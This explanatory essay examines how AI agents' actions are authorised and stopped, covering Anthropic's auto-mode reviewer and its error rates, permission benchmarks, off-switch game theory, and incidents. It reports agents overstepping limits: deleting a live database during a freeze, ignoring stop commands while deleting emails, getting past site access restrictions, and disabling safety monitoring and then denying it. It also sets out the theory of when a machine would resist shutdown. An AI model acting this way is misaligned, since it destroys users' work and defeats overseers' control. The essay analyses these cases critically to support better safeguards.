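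The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the actions that the agent has taken or proposed. It does not receive the contents of files or web pages, or the agent's explanations, because an agent that has misread its instructions could give persuasive reasons for a bad action, such as claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the reviewer missed even less overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

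One drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a particular job number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic's system blocks the action, because the user never named that job and it might belong to somebody else.

The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without review. Edits there are exempt because programmers can normally restore earlier versions. Commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer. This exemption sets the requirement according to the stakes, and it depends on the edits being reversible. A version-control system cannot restore a file that the user never added to it, and people usually leave credentials out on purpose. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a version of Claude Code this autumn and found that it still exempted permitted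 file operations in the working folder.

The reviewer starts from the rule that a request authorises only what the user's own words cover, and that anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The reviewer treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. It would also judge that the Cursor agent acted without authorisation when it deleted a database dump after its user asked whether anything could be deleted.

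The reviewer has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security (for example by turning off logs), trust code or services the user never mentioned, or skip safeguards on shared systems. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing software the project already lists. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. The reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

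By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer should never approve, whatever the user has said in the session. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves, so Anthropic has gone back to requiring an explicit signal for these actions.

When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent is supposed to find a safer way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops. The reviewer can only allow or block actions, so until one of those limits is reached, the user hears about a doubtful case only if the agent raises it.

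Text that an agent finds in a web page, an email or a file must not count as evidence of what the user wants, because the user did not write it and an attacker could have. Someone who asks for a summary of a page has not agreed to whatever instructions it contains. An agent may follow such text if the user tells it to, for example by asking it to carry out the installation steps in a particular file, but the permission covers only what the user requested. Keeping outside text away from the reviewer prevents a hostile page from influencing it directly, and a separate check warns the agent about suspicious passages. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest models also resisted nearly all of them without auto mode, so much of this resistance comes from their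 training.

### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates for the reviewer in March. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases of overreach, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

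These rates come from two passes. In the first, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons about the case in a second pass before deciding. The first pass alone would wrongly block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of overreach. Adding the second pass removes nearly all the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the overreach that gets through.

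Suppose that one action in 1,000 is overreach. In 10,000 actions, the second look prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more overreaching action. It is worthwhile unless missing an overreaching action is more than about 780 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. After a needless block, the agent usually only has to make one more attempt, so the second look seems worthwhile for everyday programming. It would not be worthwhile if the extra action it let through deleted a company's database. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

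The same figures mean that only about one block in six is correct, because the reviewer stops about eight of the 10 overreaching actions and about 40 harmless ones. Lane-keeping systems also intervene by mistake when drivers cross a line without signalling, and drivers may get annoyed and switch the system off, which an agent doesn't do.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous, but then found something in the conversation that looked like consent and did not check whether it covered the action. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent overwrote the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

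### Ambiguous requests

If the reviewer's main weakness is deciding how much a vague request covers, it should do badly on vague requests. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 such requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The user's goal was clear in each, but the request left open which items it covered, how much the action might affect or how risky it was. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

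Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project, which the reviewer never saw. But it also did badly on the 160 actions it did see. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking actions at random.

The test was deliberately hard. Someone had to decide what each ambiguous request authorised, and a user might have disagreed with some of those decisions. Even so, a reviewer that can't tell the two groups apart gets no useful information about authorisation from these requests. In such cases, asking the user would be much more useful than giving a verdict.

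### Why the error rates are not comparable

The August results look far better. In the flagged sessions Anthropic compared, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, also attacked auto mode with made-up cases. The reviewer missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

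| Test of auto mode | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach at Anthropic, March | Overreaching actions missed | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, April | Unauthorised actions missed | 81% |
| Commands shown to testers, August | Dangerous commands missed | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, August | Attacks missed, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% |
| Flagged real sessions, May to June | Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 2.4% |

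The tests in the table used different actions, so the results don't show that the product got worse in April and then recovered. Some actions are much easier to judge than others. For example, a command that wipes a disk is dangerous whatever the user said, while whether "clean up" covers a particular branch depends entirely on what the user meant. Ji and colleagues say that their figure reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Nobody seems to have repeated their test on a later version, so it is unclear how much auto mode has improved on the kind of request they tested.

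The 2.4% is a share of all sessions, including any in which the agent never tried anything harmful, whereas the other tests measure the share of known bad actions that got through. If an agent attempts at most one seriously harmful action per session, the August result is compatible with very different miss rates. Auto mode could be missing 17% of such actions, with agents attempting one in 14% of sessions, or it could be missing 81%, with agents attempting one in 3% of sessions.

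Because these were flagged sessions, the rate for all sessions could be much lower. A model scored each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored seven out of ten for severity, the threshold for serious harm. The explicitness scores may be unreliable, because they require the judgement that auto mode most often gets wrong. If the scoring model also mistakes vague remarks for consent, it will miss some of the overreach that auto mode let through, making auto mode look better than it is.

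### The same action with and without permission

A reviewer could score well on many tests by learning which actions are generally dangerous, while ignoring what the user has permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that rules this out. Each of its 50 scenarios has four sets of evidence about permission, two that allow the action and two that do not. The action stays the same, for example a refund of a particular amount to a particular customer. It might be allowed because a manager had delegated the power to make it, and forbidden because the manager had since withdrawn that power. A reviewer that always approves, or always refuses, gets half of the cases right.

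Eight guardrails (models or programs that check an agent's actions) each judged 80 permitted and 80 forbidden actions. Two of them, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got every case right. Three others approved between six and 17 of the forbidden actions and refused between eight and 15 of the permitted ones. The worst, Qwen3Guard, approved 72 of the forbidden actions. It screens for harmful content, and a refund does not count as harmful content regardless of who makes it.

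So some models change their verdict when only the authorisation changes. Jing and colleagues also gave three of the models 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules. Qwen3.5-27B judged 99.1% of them correctly and wrongly approved one, letting a man view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The safeguard model, which had made no errors on the first set, refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, often because the permission was indirect.

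Requiring both models to agree removed the one wrong approval, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B would have allowed. Adding the second model is justified only if a wrong approval is more than 171 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Frequent refusals may also lead users to switch the guardrail off or give the agent broader permissions.

A reviewer model that often fails to give usable answers can also seem to work well if we count only the forbidden actions it lets through. When the researchers asked a smaller Qwen model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, it failed to give a usable answer in about three-quarters of cases. The system blocked the action whenever this happened, so almost nothing forbidden got through.

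The reviewer in this test had the rules and the evidence in writing, which a user who types "clean up this folder" does not provide. Models scored well here and poorly on ambiguous requests. Although the two sets of scores come from different models, they and the effect of writing the scope into the request suggest that models are much better at applying a stated permission than at guessing an unstated one.

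### Predicting permission from past choices

A system could learn what a particular user tends to allow instead of interpreting one request. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an imaginary assistant share in various situations, such as booking a trip or filing a tax return. They combined a language model, given the user's earlier choices, with a method that finds other users who make similar choices.

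The combined system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. Always predicting "yes" would have been right 69% of the time, because people allowed that share of the requests in the data. When the system had only details such as age and attitude to privacy, and no record of the user's choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. Adding the user's choices from one to four earlier situations raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

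The system shared data in 15.2% of the cases in which the user would have refused. In 100 typical requests, it would wrongly share something about five times and wrongly withhold something about ten times. When it was set to decide only if it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but settled only 25.9% of requests. A user who gets 20 requests a day would have about five decided automatically, with a mistake every three or four days, and be asked about the other 15.

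The system is likely to be least useful for the most sensitive data. People largely agreed about sharing their hobbies and the music they listen to, but were split almost evenly over account credentials, driving licence numbers and passports. Other people's choices are therefore a poor guide to what any one person wants done with such sensitive data.

The system also performed poorly for people whose choices varied from one area to another. One person was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the home, but not about money, shopping or social life. The system was right about this person only 49% of the time, apparently because it applied the person's habits in one group of areas to the other. A few standing rules would have captured most of this pattern.

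These figures may be too optimistic for real use. Wu and colleagues counted only choices that people had marked as "always" or "never", which are presumably easier to predict than the rest. The choices were also hypothetical and did not interrupt anyone's work. Many clicks on real permission prompts are only habit, so a system that learned from them would have less reliable data.

### When the user is not the only one whose permission counts

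All these methods assess what the user has authorised, but some actions also need someone else's permission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases found during the company's own tests and everyday work. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got past a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and that it has notified each agency.

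A site owner's demand for a token or a fee is an explicit signal about who may have the data. A user who asks an agent to find information has not overruled that signal, and has no power to. An agent that selects actions only by whether they help with the user's task will tend to treat the restriction as an obstacle. A request for information also does not imply that the user wants the agent to submit a form in somebody's name. Similarly, the lawyer who had authority over a client's tax affairs could not sign the client's hospital forms.

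Similarly, permission to do a task rarely includes permission to change an employer's safeguards. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent later denied doing so.

Anthropic's report gives examples but no rates, so it can't show how often Claude misjudges such limits. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so it did not leave the matter to Claude's judgement.

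## Should a stop command override the machine's reading of the user?

"Stop" is a clear command, but deciding whether to obey it is hard when the machine estimates that carrying on would serve the user better. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database when its user types "stop". The agent calculates that stopping now would leave half the records in each place, and that the user probably doesn't realise this. It could obey, or it could finish the job because it believes the user would want that if they knew.

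### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. The machine's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It has a possible action and three choices. It can take the action at once, bypassing its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell the person its plan and wait for them to allow the action or switch it off.

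Suppose the machine estimates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

(0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2.

If the machine waits and the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when it is worth +10 and press the switch when it is worth −10. Waiting is therefore worth

(0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

Waiting is better because the person's decision gives the machine new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the action could turn out good or bad. Even if the machine is 99% sure the action is good, waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8.

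This holds only if the machine treats a press of the switch as evidence about what the person wants. If it treats the press as unrelated to whether the action is good, waiting only adds a chance of a pointless interruption. With a 50% chance of a random shutdown, waiting in the first example would be worth 1, so the machine would do better to act.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. They allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

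(0.6 × 10 × (1 − e)) − (0.4 × 10 × e) = 6 − 10e.

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the game by using a single probability that the person acts rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, the person allows an action worth +10 about 88% of the time, but one worth +1 only 55% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

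When the possible gain and loss are equal, as in the example, the machine should wait only if the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong. A machine that is 60% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 40% of the time, and that limit drops to 5% if the machine is 95% sure.

The same threshold determines whether the machine should obey a stop command it has already received. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time. If the machine had estimated a 60% chance that the action was good, the command lowers that estimate to 14%, and the machine should stop. If it had estimated a 95% chance, the command lowers the estimate only to 68%, and by its own estimate the machine should carry on.

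Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine is sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But this depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified, and they warn that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct. A machine that is less confident than it should be is also a problem, because it is less useful.

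In the game, the machine can learn about the person only through the off switch. If it had other ways to learn, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) considered orders in general. They compared an obedient robot, which carries out every order, with an inferring robot, which uses the orders it has received so far to estimate what the person values and then does whatever best fits that estimate.

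A robot can do no better than obey a person who always gives the best possible order. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that infers what they want can do better than an obedient one, provided its model is correct, because many orders together reveal more than the latest one alone. If someone has ordered black coffee for 30 mornings and then asks for six sugars, they may well have pressed the wrong button. The more mistakes people make, the more they eventually gain from such a robot, although the robot also takes longer to learn what they value. They give up obedience, however, because the robot ends up following only the orders it agrees with.

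In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot that inferred what the person wanted lost its advantage over an obedient robot, and could even do worse, when its model left out something the person cared about. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones, and they obeyed more often than they would have with an exactly correct model.

A robot whose model is missing features becomes disobedient because it will not follow an order that the model cannot explain. Suppose a delivery robot assumes that people care only about saving time and money. Its user orders it to take a slower, more expensive route because the usual one passes a school as the children are leaving. That route is not the best under any weighting of time and money, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. The shared-control robot whose list of goals did not include the phone had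 the same kind of problem.

Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and tests its model. After each order, it checks whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would have led it to choose the same action. If it often would have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features and did not make the others worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

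A correct list of goals doesn't always solve the problem either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine that learns only from a person's actions can remain unsure of their goal even if the person acts perfectly, because the best action for that goal may also suit another. If an action fits both goals equally well, a machine that was 95% sure of the wrong goal is still 95% sure after seeing it. A stop command can provide the evidence needed to tell the two goals apart.

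### When the machine's objective is faulty

People need a stop button most when a machine has gone wrong, but the theorem about waiting assumes that its designers specified its beliefs and objective correctly. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what happens if they did not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it has to learn.)

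In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe plan, worth 1 to the user, and a risky plan, worth 2 to half of users and −50 to the other half. One robot in ten has a plus sign where its program should have a minus, so it counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. This robot chooses the risky plan whatever it learns about the user. The error causes the loss in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 per case, which is more than the 2 that any user can gain.

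If the faulty robot can choose whether to obey a stop button, it will ignore the button because it expects a large gain from carrying on. If engineers make the button always work, the user can order the safe plan and press the button if the robot starts on the risky one. Nine robots in ten then produce 1 and the faulty one, once stopped, produces 0, for an average of 0.9.

The benefit disappears again if the faulty robot can get around the button. Carey considers rewarding the robot for stopping. With a large reward, even a robot with the correct objective stops instead of doing anything useful. With a reward equal to what the robot would have expected from carrying on, its choice depends on a trivial detail, namely whether avoiding the button brings a slight net gain or a slight net loss.

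Carey therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that can override everything else in the machine. The machine would also need some incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. The example shows that a machine's uncertainty about the user doesn't protect against errors in what it treats as certain. It doesn't show how common such errors are, since Carey picked the numbers.

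### When the machine knows something the user does not

A machine with the correct objective may still have reason to avoid the off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational, if the machine and the person each have information the other lacks.

In their example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

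| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average result is +1. The agent can raise that average to +1.75 by running legacy code without asking, since legacy code can do little harm, and asking only about modern code.

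The machine could do better still by telling the user which type of code it has. The user could then approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of +2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, it can safely leave every decision to a rational person. Limited communication is less dependable and can even make it optimal for the machine to defer less often.

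The agent moving the customer records can solve its problem in the same way. It should pause, tell the user that half the records are in each database, and offer to finish the move or reverse it. If the user still wants it to stop, the agent can no longer justify continuing on the grounds that the user doesn't know the consequences.

The original game leaves out the burden that a question places on the user. In the first example, the machine should act without asking if the question itself lowers the user's payoff by more than 4. As in Horvitz's model, this is a reason to ask less often, but a user who has typed "stop" has already made the effort to answer.

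### Should a stop command always bind?

The best reason to make stop commands binding is that people tend to give them when the machine is wrong. Suppose 95% of a machine's actions are right, and users stop 90% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. In 1,000 actions, users stop 45 wrong ones and 19 right ones. When someone tells the machine to stop, it is therefore wrong about 70% of the time, compared with 5% overall. A well-designed machine could do this calculation and obey, but stop commands exist mainly for machines with faulty models, which might not.

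A stop command also differs from the orders in Milli and colleagues' study because a needless stop usually causes only a delay. Designers can let a machine interpret most orders freely and still make it always obey a stop command. Anthropic's constitution takes roughly this approach to the company's own requests to pause.

One objection is that people sometimes give stop commands by accident or without understanding them. Milli and colleagues mention a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. Designers can deal with much of this by deciding in advance who may use the control and making it hard to press by accident. The car then doesn't have to judge in the moment whether the person pressing it is competent. A machine stopped by mistake should be easy to restart, but only with a separate command, just as cruise control stays off after the driver brakes until the driver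 resumes it.

A more serious objection is that stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops dead in the middle of overtaking may cause a crash, and a robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. In such cases, "stop" has to mean reaching a safe state as quickly as possible. Factory machines often do this by keeping their motors powered just long enough to brake. The machine still stops whenever the user tells it to, but in a way its designers have chosen.

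This exception could become a loophole, because an agent could always classify the rest of its task as necessary for a safe stop. The designer should therefore set a time limit and a short list of permitted steps before the machine starts work. The database agent might have ten seconds to finish writing the current record, but no permission to move the next one.

Even with these precautions, a binding stop command will occasionally do harm that a machine with good judgement would have avoided. That harm is reasonable to accept as long as nobody can reliably tell a machine with good judgement from one that is merely confident.

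### The database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had also put the restriction in writing. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that a file of instructions for the agent prohibited changes without explicit permission and required it to show every proposed change first. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged breaking this rule and said it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It also falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The app was only a demonstration, but Lemkin estimated he had lost about 100 hours of work.

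The agent's explanation is poor evidence of why it acted. A language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the real cause, and this agent was already wrong about the recovery. It may have processed the rule but put more weight on repairing what looked like a fault, or the rule may have had little influence on its choice of command.

The freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still change the live database because Replit used the same database for testing and for the finished app. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin complained in a post that there was no way to enforce a freeze, and said the agent broke another one seconds later.

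Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a mode in which the agent could only plan. The company also began separating test databases from live ones, which Replit's documentation now describes as standard. The separation limits the damage when the agent disobeys, but doesn't make it more likely to obey.

### The inbox that an agent kept deleting

Summer Yue's agent, OpenClaw, failed to follow her instruction to ask before acting, and then her instruction to stop. In posts that Willison reproduced, Yue says she had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation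 to fit the model's limited working memory. Yue says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

Yue's messages from her phone also failed to stop the agent. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then told it to stop and not do anything, and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete old emails until she reached the computer.

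The software may not have recognised these messages as stop commands. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that OpenClaw's earlier tests covered single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" in a test version numbered for the day after Yue's post, and its current list also includes "stop don't do anything". These phrases closely match Yue's messages, so her experience probably prompted the change.

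A stop order may have to wait if the software treats it as an ordinary message. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, ordinary messages do not interrupt a command already under way, and in some settings the agent doesn't receive them until the whole run ends. It is unclear which setting Yue was using, or whether the software worked the same way in February. But the model may have kept deleting emails without having received any of her orders to stop.

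Software can respond immediately to a fixed list of phrases, but the list cannot cover everything a frightened user might type. A language model can interpret almost any wording, but only once it receives the message. Designers could combine the two by having the software pause a risky task whenever the user sends any message, then having the model interpret it. Many of these pauses would be unnecessary, but each would last only a few seconds.

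### Was the command outweighed, lost or never enforced?

The theory of the off switch is about machines that receive a command, understand it and calculate that they should carry on. Neither incident clearly fits. Yue's first instruction apparently disappeared from the model's working memory, and her later ones may not have reached it in time. The Replit agent's case is closer because it could still refer to its instructions afterwards, but nobody has shown that it weighed the freeze against what Lemkin would want.

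To find out which failure occurred, investigators need a record of the exact text the model received before each action. If the stop command is in that text and the model carried on, the model either misunderstood it or gave more weight to something else. If the command is missing, the software around the model lost or delayed it. Asking the agent can't replace this record. Yue's agent apologised and promised it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but compaction can remove a promise made in conversation as easily as the original instruction.

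The remedies differ too. Making a model less certain about what its user wants may help if the model gives its own reading of the user more weight than a command, but it doesn't help if the model never receives the command. Developers can prevent the loss of an instruction by storing it outside the conversation and supplying it again before every action. They can enforce a freeze by removing the agent's permission to change the database.

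Cutting off the agent's access from outside works despite all of these failures, because it does not depend on the model receiving, remembering or accepting a stop command. Yue eventually stopped her agent this way, but she had to run to another computer to do it. A stop button on her phone that ended the program directly would have saved many of the emails.
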